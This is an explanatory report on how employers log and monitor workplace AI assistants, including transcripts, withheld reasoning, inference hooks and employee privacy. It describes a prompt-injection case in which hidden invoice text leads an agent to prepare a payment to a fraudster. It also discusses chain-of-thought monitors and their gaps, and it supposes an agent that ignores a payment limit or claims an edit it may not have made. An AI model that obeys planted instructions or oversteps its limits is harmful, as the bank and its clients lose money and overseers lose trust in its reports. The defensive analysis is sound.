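# When the employer, not the AI developer, monitors a workplace assistant and its reasoning

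## Who deploys, who watches and what gets recorded

A workplace AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that an organisation licenses for its staff. Some assistants only answer questions in a chat window. Others are agents that can open files, run code, send email or change records in other systems with little supervision. The best-known products include Anthropic's Claude Enterprise, OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

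An employer that pays for a workplace assistant can usually get a record of what its employees typed and what the assistant answered or did, and sometimes a partial account of how the assistant reasoned. Employers collect these records for ordinary purposes such as security and bookkeeping. The records are also relevant to whether a model is about to do something harmful and whether anyone would notice in time, questions that AI safety researchers have mostly put to the companies that train the models. An employer that uses the records to monitor the model also monitors its own staff, because the records include what they typed.

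### The parties

The developer trains the model and usually sells access to it. The customer buys the assistant and, in nearly all the cases that follow, is also the employer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they run, distinguishes the developer, the deployer who serves the model, and the end user who types the requests. Each can cheat in a different way. For instance, a deployer can misstate which model it runs, and a user can spread suspicious requests over many accounts.

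Customers may use a model through a cloud company, and who handles their data then depends on which service they use. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic is the data processor (roughly, the party that handles data on the customer's behalf) when a customer uses Claude through Anthropic's own programming interface or Microsoft's Foundry. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon is the processor. Google offers Claude under both arrangements. Two banks that use the same model may therefore have to ask different companies what happened to a prompt.

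In the customer's organization, a few administrators control accounts, permissions and logs through settings pages called the admin console. In Claude Enterprise, the most senior administrator, the Primary Owner, switches on the compliance interface, which lets the customer's own software export logs and transcripts. Anthropic's *Visibility*, a lesson for administrators, advises switching it on before staff get access, because some kinds of record are kept only from that point. It also advises assigning someone to review the records, because "a record no one reviews isn't actually a control". Employees who use the assistant choose none of these settings and may not know what they are.

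### One request, from the keyboard and back

Ruth Dunne, an invented employee, handles business loans at a bank that has Claude Enterprise. She asks Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, to read a builder's loan file and prepare the next payment.

The application on her laptop produces telemetry, which is data about how the software runs, and the bank can send this to its own monitoring system. In current versions, Cowork's telemetry leaves out prompts and answers unless the bank chooses to include them, but Anthropic notes that it always includes email addresses and the paths of connected folders, whose names can reveal a good deal. The bank may also have each prompt sent first to a server run by its security team or a supplier, which allows or refuses the prompt before Claude answers.

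On receiving the request, the developer identifies the account and meters the use. Automated classifiers also check conversations against the usage policy, the developer's rules on what customers and users may do with its models. A flag is an automated signal that a conversation, or a pattern of them, may involve misuse or misbehaviour. If a classifier flags Ruth's chat, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Even without a flag, developers keep logs to help them spot abuse. Ansari found that OpenAI keeps these for 30 days by default and Google's cloud for a standard 90 days.

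Before answering, the model writes out its raw reasoning, also called the chain of thought, which the bank does not get. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns it. A customer's software can request a reasoning summary, a shorter account written by a different model, and on recent Claude models the programming interface omits even the summary unless the software asks for it. The full text comes back only in encrypted form, so that the model can resume its work on the next turn. OpenAI's interface does not return raw reasoning text either. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, whereas the Claude 4 models return a summary. Customers who pay by use still pay for all the hidden text, and they can see how long it was.

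Summaries can also go missing by accident. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a commenter reproduced a fault in which requests for the short version returned empty summaries on several models.

Finally, Ruth receives the answer and the results of anything the agent did. The transcript is the record of the whole session. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* lists its contents as prompts, responses, tool calls (the agent's commands to other software) and related files. The transcript does not include the reasoning. An activity log records events, such as Ruth logging in at 9:02 or an administrator changing a setting, and contains no conversation. The table gives the periods Anthropic sets for Claude Enterprise.

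| Record | Contents | Who holds or reads it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript of a chat | Prompts, answers, files | Customer, through the compliance interface | Until someone deletes it, or for a period the customer sets (at least 30 days) |
| Transcript of an agent session on a staff machine | Prompts, answers, tool calls | Customer, through the compliance interface | Six years, unless the customer sets a limit |
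| Activity log | Logins, settings, file events | Customer | Six years |
| Telemetry | Usage and performance, with some content if the customer turns it on | Customer's own monitoring system | As the customer decides |
| Flagged conversation | Prompts and answers, plus classifier scores | Developer | Up to two years for text, seven for scores |

All this applies to the developer's finished product. A bank that builds its own assistant on the developer's programming interface has to store the conversations itself, because the export doesn't include their text, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*.

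Some customers negotiate zero data retention, under which the developer does not store prompts and answers after serving a request. Anthropic may still keep flagged material and whatever the law requires, and the ordinary Claude Enterprise chat product does not qualify for the arrangement. The customer can still store copies that its own software makes. But zero retention can also leave the employer seeing less, because the compliance interface does not capture agent sessions that run under it on staff machines.

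### Why anyone reads the reasoning

A model's reasoning may show what it intends to do next, whereas an action often becomes visible too late to stop. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated monitor that reads the reasoning and flags suspicious cases, so that someone can block the action or look more closely. One of its examples is a model that writes, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A payment log would show only the transfer, but the reasoning also shows that the instruction came from a website rather than the employee.

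There is a technical argument for expecting such admissions. Present models can carry out only so many steps in sequence before they must write something down, so on hard tasks the written reasoning serves as working memory, and by default people can read it. On easy tasks models don't need to write their reasoning down, so a monitor depends on their habit of doing so. Korbak and colleagues therefore warn that harmless-looking reasoning is weak evidence that a model is harmless. Still, OpenAI's researchers judged in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. Monitorability is the usual word for how well a reader of the reasoning can predict or detect what a model does. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), an industry document, calls monitorability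 fragile, and in some recent models it has already begun to decline.

### Four interests

Leaks are probably the employer's most familiar worry. *Is It Safe to Use ChatGPT for Work?* (Illingworth, 2026) describes how staff of the Dutch city of Eindhoven uploaded personal data about residents and colleagues to public AI websites in autumn 2025, including documents from youth care. The council discovered this by sampling its own outgoing traffic but could not establish how much had been uploaded. The broadcaster NOS later put the figure at more than 1,000 documents in one month. The council could at least have counted the documents if staff had used an assistant that it licensed and logged. Employers also need to satisfy regulators and watch for agents that may delete the wrong files. They also want to know what they are getting for their money. Anthropic's *Get started with smart reports*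 describes a feature that summarizes a sample of a team's transcripts for managers, covering what the work was, what it cost and where it got stuck.

The developer has to consider all its customers. It wants to catch people who use its model to write malware, and to learn when the model misbehaves in ways that testing missed. It also wants to stop rivals from copying the model. One way to do this is to train another system on the model's outputs, and raw reasoning is especially useful for such training. Anthropic says that it returns summaries of its models' reasoning to prevent misuse, and several of its models may refuse a request to reproduce their reasoning in the answer. The developer's interest in withholding raw reasoning conflicts directly with the interest of an employer who wants to check an agent's thinking.

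Older forms of monitoring show more clearly what employees stand to lose. In *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, the pharmacist Lannie Duong described an employer that timed her appointments and asked in performance reviews why patients took so long, though some of them needed interpreters. Conversations with an assistant can be more intimate than appointment times. Illingworth's *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (2026) mentions health questions, applications for other jobs and grievances about a manager. It also reports that, as of September 2026, nobody had shown an employer disciplining an employee for the contents of prompts to a company AI tool. So the danger so far lies mostly in what employers could do with these tools, but such uses are plausible. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026)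 reports that the chatbot, when asked for a covert product that profiles employees, wrote a specification that included estimating who was likely to file a formal complaint.

Outsiders have no account, no contract with the developer, and usually don't know that an assistant was involved. They include the Eindhoven families whose files went to a website, a hospital that a criminal attacks using code from someone's work assistant, and a client who loses money because an agent misread a document. They depend entirely on someone else to read the log and act on it.

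These interests can conflict within a single export. Suppose a fraudster has tampered with an invoice in the builder's loan file, adding an instruction in white text on a white page for any AI that reads it to pay a different account. Ruth's agent prepares that transfer. An analyst on the bank's security team reads the transcript, spots the planted text and stops the payment, so neither the bank nor the builder loses money. Ruth benefits too, because the transcript proves that she never asked for the other account.

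In the afternoon Ruth uses the same assistant to draft a complaint that her manager presses staff to approve loans before the checks are complete, and that the strain has brought back her migraines. This conversation goes into the same store under the same user identifier. If the manager persuades someone with access to search for his name, he learns of the complaint before Ruth has decided to send it. She loses her privacy and may well decide not to send the complaint, which would also harm future clients if loans continue to be approved too early. Privacy scholars use the term "secondary use" for cases where data collected for one purpose serves another. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026) lists it among the harms of a related practice, the use of biometric tools to analyse employees' access patterns.

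### Monitoring the model and monitoring the employee

Monitoring can check whether the assistant did, or was about to do, something nobody authorised. It can also check whether an employee broke a rule, wasted time or said something the employer dislikes. These two uses call for different readers and different consequences. A fault in the model leads to a blocked action or a report to the developer, while a finding about the employee may lead to a disciplinary hearing.

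The transcript includes both the assistant's conduct and Ruth's messages, because the conduct makes sense only alongside the instructions the assistant received. A transfer to an unknown account might be the model's error, an outsider's trick or Ruth's own fraud, and the analyst has to read what Ruth typed to tell which. Exporting only the reasoning would not keep Ruth's migraines out of the record, because a model at work typically restates what the user has asked.

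Some products try to separate the two at the stage of reporting. Smart reports are off by default, and they replace employees' names with "User" unless an administrator has allowed viewers to reveal them, and the system logs each reveal. Managers cannot query them about health, union activity or whistleblowing, and Anthropic states that employers should not use the reports to judge individuals or make employment decisions. The reports still show the number and cost of personal or off-topic sessions. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats*, treats the feature as plain surveillance and doubts that the anonymity will hold. That doubt seems reasonable for small teams, where a description of the task may identify the person. The larger gap is that these safeguards apply only to the reports, and an administrator with the right key can still fetch the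 underlying transcripts through the compliance interface.

Leaving conversations out of the record altogether helps only partly. 15Five's *Claude integration* never reads prompts or answers, but it still brings Claude usage data into software for managing staff. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) presents a stricter tool, which finds unapproved AI agents on staff computers and records tool names but no content or activity logs. The paper also treats the retention period and the list of people who may query the data as part of the design. Claude's compliance interface offers one such check on access. According to Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration*, the activity log records each query. If someone at the bank searched for Ruth's complaint through that interface, the log would show which access key they used and when.

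## Claude Enterprise: transcripts without the reasoning

An employer with Claude Enterprise can use Anthropic's Compliance API to export almost everything its staff and Claude write to each other, but not Claude's reasoning.

### Keys and permissions

According to Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API*, only the Primary Owner sees the switch for the Compliance API. Owners, the next rank of administrators, see the settings page without the switch, and Admins do not see the page. If a large company has several organizations linked under one parent account, the parent's Primary Owner decides for all of them.

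Software also needs one of two types of key, a kind of long password, before it can fetch anything. An Admin API key gives access only to the activity log, which Anthropic calls the Activity Feed. A Compliance Access Key can also give access to chats, uploaded files, projects and agent sessions, depending on the permissions its creator selects. Separate permissions cover the company's roles and settings, and deleting content. The Primary Owner can create a key that covers every linked organization, while an Owner can create one only for their own organization.

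A single permission covers reading all content, so a security team that wants to inspect an agent's tool calls gets a key that can also read Ruth's chats. The list of agent sessions from staff machines cannot be filtered by person, but each entry carries a user identifier and usually an email address, so a short script can pick out one employee's sessions. A key with the deletion permission can erase a chat immediately and permanently, but it cannot delete agent sessions.

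Customers can also pass the data to outside security products. According to Anthropic's *Claude now works with more security and compliance tools* (2026), there were 28 such connections in May 2026 and more than 100 later. Each supplier a customer connects may then hold employees' conversations.

New events appear in the activity log within a minute and stay for six years, regardless of how long the customer keeps chats. If the bank deletes chats after 30 days, the log will still show two years later that Ruth started a chat on a certain afternoon and uploaded a file, but the interface will no longer be able to return what she wrote. If Ruth deletes the chat herself, the interface still lists it, with the time of deletion but no text. To keep the text longer, the bank has to copy it to its own archive before it is deleted.

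### What the transcripts leave out

Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* covers the agents: Cowork, Claude Code (the programming agent), the add-ins for Microsoft and Google office programs, the Chrome extension, and Claude Tag, which answers in Slack. Employers retrieve ordinary chats through another part of the same interface. For sessions on employees' computers, Anthropic builds the transcript from the requests that reach its own servers, so the employer doesn't need to install anything on those computers. By default, the interface cuts each tool input or result at 10,000 bytes, a few pages of text, but the reviewer's software can request about a hundred times as much. Passwords and personal data appear unmasked in the transcripts.

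Anthropic says of the transcripts that "Thinking blocks are never included." A thinking block is the part of a response that contains the model's reasoning. The exclusion applies to sessions on staff machines and in the cloud. It also covers reasoning summaries, because they appear in the same blocks.

The transcripts have other gaps, and some of them matter for safety:

- Claude Code sessions that run through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, or that use an API key instead of a Claude Enterprise login.
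- Claude Code sessions that run in the cloud instead of on the employee's machine.
- Sessions on staff machines under zero data retention. A query for one of these returns the same "not found" error as a query for a session that never existed.
- Anything on the laptop that the program never sends to Anthropic. If Claude runs a script that deletes a folder, the transcript shows the command and whatever output came back, which may not mention the folder.
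- The system prompt (the standing instructions an application gives the model), the definitions of the tools, and the contents of images and PDFs.
- An answer that the employee cancels before it finishes.

Anthropic may also withhold individual messages under its own data-handling policies. The interface labels these messages "not captured", the same label it uses when no record exists.

Because PDFs are missing from the transcripts, an analyst may not see the hidden instruction in the tampered invoice from Ruth's loan file. If Cowork extracts the invoice's text with a tool, the instruction appears in the transcript, but if the application sends Claude the PDF itself, the analyst sees only a placeholder and has to track down the file.

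### What a programmer can request

A programmer who builds directly on Claude can get somewhat more than the compliance officer can. In Anthropic's API, a thinking block has a text field and a signature, and the "display" setting controls what the text field contains.

The "summarized" setting fills the field with a summary of the reasoning, which the model that did the thinking never receives, and the "omitted" setting leaves the field empty. Anthropic presents omitting the summary as a way to make the answer start arriving sooner. Models up to Claude Opus 4.6 send the summary by default, whereas Opus 4.7 and nearly all later models omit it. A company that relied on the default when it moved its software from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 would have stopped receiving summaries without choosing to.

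The signature holds the complete reasoning in encrypted form, which the customer cannot read. The customer's software stores the signature and sends it back with the next message, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it. The servers ignore anything a programmer writes into an empty text field before sending the block back.

A third setting, "updates", is in beta. It hides the reasoning but returns summaries of the short progress notes that recent models can write between tool calls for whoever is watching. The models write fewer of these notes at higher effort and in long chains of tool calls, when a person would find the work hardest to follow.

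When a model refuses a request to set out its reasoning in the answer, the interface labels the refusal "reasoning_extraction". An honest auditor has an obvious reason to make such a request and can be refused too. Anthropic advises reading the thinking blocks instead, but these give the auditor only the summary.

### One coding session, four readers

Suppose an engineer at Ruth's bank asks Claude Code to find out why the login test fails after an hour, a task much like one in Anthropic's documentation. The model reasons about the likely cause, opens some files and finds that the code never renews a token (a temporary pass that keeps a user logged in) after it expires. It writes a progress note, edits auth.py and reports the fix.

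The engineer sees the request, the answer and the edits. According to McCanna's *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, pressing Ctrl+O shows a summary of the reasoning. The session log on disk also holds thinking blocks, but when McCanna opened one, it contained a signature of about 600 characters and no text.

An administrator with a Compliance Access Key gets the request, the answer, the tool calls and their results, but not the reasoning. The progress note is probably missing too, because it is sent as a thinking block. So the engineer can read a summary of the agent's reasoning that the bank's compliance team cannot export.

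If the bank buys the finished product, the transcripts contain no reasoning. If a programmer builds the same agent on the programming interface, they can request the summary of the reasoning and store it with the bank's own records of the conversation.

Anthropic holds the decryption key, so it is the only one of the four that can read the full text, though its staff may not do so. A separate dispute, over who should review signs of misuse, arose over Claude Fable 5.

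| Part of the session | Engineer using Claude Code | Administrator with a Compliance Access Key | Programmer using the API | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool calls and results | Yes | Yes, with long ones cut short | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning summary | Yes | No | If the software asks for it | Yes |
| Raw reasoning | Encrypted | No | Encrypted | Yes |

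A sample transcript in Anthropic's documentation illustrates what the administrator is missing. An engineer asks Claude to fix a failing test. Claude reads the test file and then says it has updated it, but the sample contains no command that edits anything. Anthropic probably shortened the example. In a real transcript, though, a reviewer would need to know whether the edit happened out of view or never happened, and the reasoning would be an obvious place to look.

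### Telemetry and the old offer from sales

A customer can use telemetry to log the requests and responses that pass between Claude Code and Anthropic, including the system prompt and every earlier message. But according to Anthropic, Claude Code always strips the extended thinking from these logs, "regardless of other settings". Switching on content in Cowork's telemetry adds only prompts, answers and tool inputs.

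Claude Code's telemetry is more useful for tracking the agent's actions. It records whether each tool call went ahead and whether a person or an automatic rule decided. When an automated classifier blocks a call, the log can show which built-in rule led to the block, such as the rule against data exfiltration. Several versions also sent a separate "safety event" in such cases, but Anthropic has since withdrawn it. Customers can now see that Claude Code refused a call, but not always which check refused it. The telemetry can also include the "reasoning_extraction" label, so an employer may learn that an employee tried to extract the model's reasoning, even though the employer cannot see that reasoning.

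In late 2025, Anthropic invited customers who needed the full reasoning of Claude 4 models "in rare cases" to contact its sales team. The current documentation no longer includes that invitation in the matching passage, and any guide that says a setting will reveal the full reasoning is wrong about current models. An ordinary Claude Enterprise subscription does not include full access either. McCanna still says that full access "requires an enterprise agreement", and Anthropic may well be willing to negotiate one privately.

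### The argument over withheld reasoning

Anthropic leaves out the reasoning mainly to prevent distillation, which is copying a model by training another on its outputs. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes distillation campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts. Encryption alone did not stop them, because a user could alter the messages before an encrypted block and send the whole conversation back, which could get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it.

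Anthropic now checks that everything before the block is unchanged. If anything has changed, the request fails unless the customer has agreed to let the servers drop the block. The check applies to accounts created since August 31, 2026 on Claude Fable 5.1 and the three Claude 5.5 models, and to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. It also affects honest customers, because many agents shorten old messages or change tools partway through a task. Anthropic acknowledges that such software may need rewriting.

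The company also argues on safety grounds that a copied model can gain Claude's abilities without the safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. This argument is about protecting outsiders, who would be the victims. It could be right even though it also serves Anthropic's commercial interests.

McCanna argues that an organization that must explain what its agent did can log inputs, outputs and actions, but its own files won't contain the reasoning that connected them. McCanna writes that this is "worth knowing before you promise anyone an audit trail", and compares the summary of the reasoning to an image saved in a format that discards detail. Anthropic answers that summaries preserve the key ideas. That may be true, but a customer has no original to check a summary against. A bank would not notice if the summarizing model dropped the one sentence in which the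 agent decided to ignore a payment limit.

How much the bank loses without the raw reasoning depends partly on how well that reasoning reveals what a model is doing, which is disputed. The loss is fairly clear for debugging, because an engineer who wants to know why an agent picked the wrong account would gain from reading the full text, even if it were an imperfect guide.

The argument for hiding reasoning to prevent copying is strongest for new, anonymous accounts, where Anthropic finds the abuse most concentrated. It looks weaker for a bank with a signed contract and a known address. Anthropic could reply that an honest customer may still leak transcripts. On four of its newest models, an encrypted block of reasoning can be used only by the account that produced it or a linked account, and Anthropic says this is partly meant to protect transcripts that customers share or lose. Raw reasoning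 in a bank's archive would have no such protection. Still, the sales team's old offer suggests that Anthropic once thought it could manage this risk for selected customers.

Concern about copying does not explain why the compliance interface leaves out the summaries too, since Anthropic already gives them to any programmer who asks. There may be no summary to export if Claude Code never requested one. Privacy is another possible reason. Anthropic notes that thinking blocks can contain private information, and Ruth might be glad that her manager cannot read the model's speculation about her migraines. But her own messages about them remain in the transcript, so the omission protects her only a little.

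Access to Claude's reasoning has kept narrowing since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Summaries from the early Claude 4 models opened with a few lines more detailed than the rest, but summaries from Claude Mythos Preview no longer include that opening. An employer that plans its oversight around today's summaries should allow for the possibility that later models will provide less.

### Stopping a request before the model runs

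Anthropic has meanwhile given employers more power to block through inference hooks, which it launched in beta in August 2026. On November 5, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*, it presented the hooks as part of a larger set of controls for Claude Enterprise, with a security center, centralized management and additional access controls, several of them in beta. The notes mention no new access to reasoning. Anthropic's *Compliance API* also explains how customers can send changes on a "Security posture" page to their own security tools.

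An inference hook sends Ruth's prompts to the bank's security server before Claude answers. According to Anthropic's *Inference hooks*, the server receives the whole conversation so far and has five seconds by default to allow or deny the request. If it denies the request, Ruth sees the reason, and the activity log records the denial. The server cannot edit a prompt, for example by blacking out an account number.

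Each time a tool returns a result, the conversation goes to the server again before the model continues. An optional setting also submits the agent's tool calls before they run. In the case of the tampered invoice, the server could catch the hidden instruction when the file's text comes back, or the transfer to the unknown account before any money moves. This is close to the monitor that Korbak and colleagues proposed, except that the bank's server checks only the conversation and the action. Anthropic describes the server as seeing what the user sees, and lists transcript text, tool calls, results and text from attachments, but not reasoning. A planted instruction appears in the file's text, but if the model makes a bad decision on its own, there may be no evidence of it until the tool call.

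The protection also depends on the bank's server staying up. If the server fails or responds too late, a setting determines whether requests stop or go through unchecked. After repeated failures, Anthropic stops contacting the server for a while and applies that setting to every request. A bank that lets requests through to avoid interrupting its staff could therefore go without any checks until the server recovers.

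Employers can use hooks to monitor employees as easily as they monitor agents. Anthropic's suggested uses include measuring how staff use Claude and enforcing working hours. A trial setting called shadow mode collects verdicts without blocking anything, so staff get no message that might alert them. The server can also allow every prompt and keep a copy. If Ruth then deleted her draft complaint from Claude, the bank would still have the text in its own archive.

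Hooks do not work on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, or for software that a customer builds on the API. The server receives no images, so a screenshot of a confidential document passes without inspection. Some model calls that Anthropic makes on a customer's behalf also bypass the server, including those that build smart reports. The bank can check the text Ruth sends to Claude, but not the calls in which a model reads a sample of her team's transcripts and summarizes them for her manager.

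## ChatGPT Enterprise and Microsoft 365 Copilot: the employer's access to employees' chats

ChatGPT Enterprise and Microsoft 365 Copilot also give employers the text of employees' chats. Employers download ChatGPT messages from OpenAI, while Microsoft puts a copy of Copilot messages in a hidden folder in the employee's work mailbox, where the employer's legal team can search it. Neither record appears to include the model's reasoning.

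### OpenAI's Compliance Platform

OpenAI launched its compliance interface in July 2024 and later made it part of a larger Compliance Platform. OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) gave three purposes: complying with regulations in areas such as finance and health data, preserving evidence for legal proceedings, and preventing leaks. All three concern what staff do with information, and OpenAI added logs of what a company's AI agents do only later.

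The platform covers the Enterprise and Edu plans. OpenAI says that each user on the smaller ChatGPT Business plan has their own chat history and chooses what to share.

A ChatGPT workspace has owners and, below them, admins. According to OpenAI's *Managing Admin keys in Admin Console*, both can create keys for other software to use, but only an owner can create one that gives access to conversation messages. An admin can still grant access to some other logs, including logins and the use of connected apps, which can also be revealing. Elastic, whose software stores and searches logs, publishes a sample entry in which an employee searches Slack through ChatGPT. It contains the search terms and the employee's city, time zone and map coordinates.

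An owner's new key may have every available permission and no expiry date by default. An owner who accepts those defaults to get a cost report may also give the reporting software access to everyone's chats. OpenAI advises choosing only the permissions the software needs. The console shows who created each key and when it was last used. A key stops working if the employer deactivates its creator's account. This is a sensible precaution, but it could halt the company's export when an owner leaves.

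The company would then have a month to notice, because the platform keeps logs for only 30 days. OpenAI tells customers who want a longer record to download the logs continuously and store them. This takes little skill, since OpenAI (2025) publishes ready-made scripts for it. Uploaded files disappear after 48 hours, according to *ChatGPT_ How to Connect and Collect*, Reveal's guide to a tool for gathering legal evidence. After that, the employer can still read the conversation about a file but cannot retrieve the file itself. If the fraud in Ruth's loan file came to light a week later, and the bank had not been copying uploads, its analyst could examine the tampered invoice only if it was still in the bank's own records.

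Ruth's own history can last much longer. OpenAI says that chats stay in a user's account by default until the user deletes them, and that an owner can set a limit of 90 days or more. A bank that never set up a download could therefore export less of Ruth's history than she could see in her account.

### Searches, rankings and private chats

OpenAI lists 14 companies whose products can take in at least some of the logs. These products look for different things. Cyberhaven's *ChatGPT Enterprise Documentation* describes a leak-prevention tool that inspects conversations and attached files for sensitive data. Sumo Logic's *ChatGPT Compliance* describes a security dashboard that also flags sensitive content, and that ranks the ten employees with the most conversations and the ten who send the most messages. A high rank might indicate a stolen account, but a manager could just as easily use the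 ranking to judge who relies on ChatGPT too much.

Reveal's tool lets an investigator collect an employee's conversations by entering the employee's email address and a start date. The results can be misleading. The date filter applies to individual messages, so a search that starts on Tuesday leaves out Monday's messages from a conversation that spans both days. If an employee shares a chat and a colleague continues it, the employee's messages may also appear in the colleague's file.

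Employees may also believe that some chats are private when they aren't. A temporary chat never appears in the employee's history, but Reveal still collects it. Elastic's field list includes a marker for temporary chats, so an investigator could filter for them. If an employee rewrites a prompt, Reveal keeps the original and its answer. It always collects the transcript of a voice conversation, and the investigator can choose to collect the audio too.

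Locked chats are a newer example. In August 2026 Android Authority's *ChatGPT could soon let you lock chats behind a PIN or fingerprint* (2026) reported on unreleased code for the feature. The code included explanations for users, which said that a lock would keep a chat's title and content out of the sidebar, history and search results but didn't mention employers. OpenAI now states that messages from locked chats in Enterprise and Edu workspaces still go into the compliance logs, and that the PIN "does not prevent authorized access through the Compliance Platform". The bank can therefore still get access to Ruth's locked chats, although the lock may keep out a colleague who borrows her laptop.

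OpenAI seems to have been slow to update its description of employers' access to chats. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded an edit to OpenAI's enterprise privacy page in late May 2026. The earlier version stated that within an organization "only end users can view their conversations". The new version states that administrators can view, export and delete them, and OpenAI's contract terms give administrators similar powers. Employers had been able to export conversations for almost two years before the edit, so an employee who checked the page during that time could have wrongly concluded that their employer had no access to their chats.

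### Whether the ChatGPT logs contain reasoning

OpenAI's help page on the platform doesn't mention reasoning, and the field lists that log companies publish suggest employers don't receive it. In Elastic's list, an entry for a chat message can hold the text, the model's name, the tools it used and the web addresses it cited, but has no field for the reasoning or a summary of it. Sumo Logic's sample of an answer from GPT-5.2 Pro has no such field either.

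The log for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, records how much reasoning effort the user asked for and how many tokens (fragments of words) the model spent on reasoning. In Elastic's sample, the model produced 1,800 tokens, of which 600 were reasoning, and the reply was one sentence: "Refactored timeline.tsx and split the remediation view." Other entries record the agent's tool calls. The employer can therefore see what Codex did and how much it reasoned, but not the content of its reasoning.

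It is less clear whether employers can see the reasoning of workspace agents, which employees build in ChatGPT for repeated tasks. These agents can run on a schedule or answer questions in Slack. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) promises "traces for every run of every agent" through the compliance interface. OpenAI doesn't define "trace", which programmers often use for a step-by-step record that may or may not include reasoning. The events it lists include runs, messages the agent wrote, calls to connected apps, and changes to the agent's memory. Elastic describes the field for an agent's messages as holding "displayable" text, which would presumably exclude hidden reasoning. A customer that needs to know would have to ask OpenAI or inspect its own logs.

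Unlike Claude's transcripts, the agent logs include the agent's standing instructions. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, a reviewer can check whether its builder told it to. The logs also record when the agent needs a person's approval. OpenAI requires approval by default for actions that change data in other systems, but the employee who builds the agent can change this. Before anything goes wrong, a bank could search its logs for payment agents that act without approval.

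### Copilot's audit log and the hidden mailbox folder

Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs. An employer reviews its use through Purview, Microsoft's tools for compliance and data security. Purview offers two main records, an audit log and a copy of the conversation.

Every time someone uses Copilot, the system adds an entry to the audit log. According to Microsoft, the entry shows who used Copilot, when and where, and which files, sites or other resources Copilot opened to answer. Most organizations already have auditing switched on and need no further set-up. Microsoft keeps the entries for 180 days by default.

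The audit log entry leaves out what the employee and Copilot wrote. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* says this is deliberate, for privacy and security, and notes that the log also omits the subject line and body of emails. CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026), a consultant's guide, also tells administrators not to expect prompt text. A person needs one of two audit roles to search the log.

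File names alone can reveal a lot. If Ruth asked Copilot how to make a complaint, and it opened the bank's whistleblowing policy and a letter from her doctor, the entry would refer to both.

The log's usefulness for safety depends on that list being complete, and for a time it wasn't. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros (2025) describes a gap that an outside author reported and Microsoft eventually closed. To test the fix, the site asked Copilot to summarize a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference, and the audit entry named the file. The wording of the test suggests that, before the fix, someone could keep a file out of the log by telling Copilot not to cite it. An employee could have done this deliberately to read confidential files unnoticed, or accidentally by asking for a summary without links.

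The conversation itself goes into the hidden mailbox folder. Microsoft says the folder wasn't designed for users or administrators to open directly. Investigators search it with Purview's eDiscovery tool, which finds and exports material for legal cases and internal inquiries. *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026), a guide for investigators, also covers Copilot's "memories", the details it keeps about a user for later conversations.

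How long the copy lasts depends on the employer's retention policy. Microsoft's *Apply retention policies to Copilot prompts and responses* says that existing policies don't include the newer Copilot setting, so an administrator has to select it. A bank that keeps every email for seven years may therefore have no matching rule for Copilot.

Microsoft says the copy in the folder includes what users type, the ready-made prompts they select, and the text, links and references in the answers. Its description doesn't mention reasoning. Microsoft says the copy leaves out messages showing that an answer is in progress because these "don't have business value". That is reasonable for a message that only tells the user to wait, but someone investigating an agent's mistake might well want a progress message that named the step the agent was taking.

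### Tools that search on their own

Someone has to search the audit log and the mailbox copy to find problems, but Purview also has tools that check for them continuously. One of these, Communication Compliance, checks messages, including Copilot prompts and answers, against rules the employer sets, and sends any matches to a reviewer. The rules can cover harassment, threats, confidential data or particular words. They can also cover attempts to manipulate the model with planted instructions, so the tool can help protect the assistant too.

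Insider Risk Management combines signals about a person, such as unusual downloads and risky prompts to an AI tool, into alerts for investigators. Microsoft designed it to catch employees who steal or leak data. Both tools replace employees' names with pseudonyms by default and log what reviewers do. These protections are useful, but the content can still reveal who wrote it, as with Claude's smart reports.

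Employers can also build their own agents in Copilot Studio, and compliance managers can read transcripts of conversations with these agents in another Purview tool. According to Microsoft, an employer cannot turn off the collection of activity, but it can disable the audit logs and set a retention policy that prevents Purview from keeping the text. An employer can use these settings to protect its staff's privacy, but it then loses the evidence if an agent misbehaves.

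### One complaint in two systems

Suppose Ruth's bank has both products. At ten past two she opens a locked chat in ChatGPT and types, "Martin Hale keeps pushing us to approve loans before the checks are done. Help me complain." She then reconsiders, removes Hale's name and sends the prompt again.

Both versions should reach the compliance log within about half an hour, under Ruth's work email address. The bank's archive downloads them that night. Ruth deletes the chat the next morning, which removes it from her history but not from the archive. Six months later, during an argument about Ruth's performance, someone in the personnel department searches the archive for "Hale" and finds the first version.

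OpenAI logs every authenticated request to its interface, including those the bank's software made to fetch the messages. But the software fetches everyone's messages every night, and OpenAI can't see what happens in the archive afterwards. Only the bank's archive could log the search for Hale's name, if the bank had set it up to do so. Anthropic's query log has the same limitation once a customer has copied the data.

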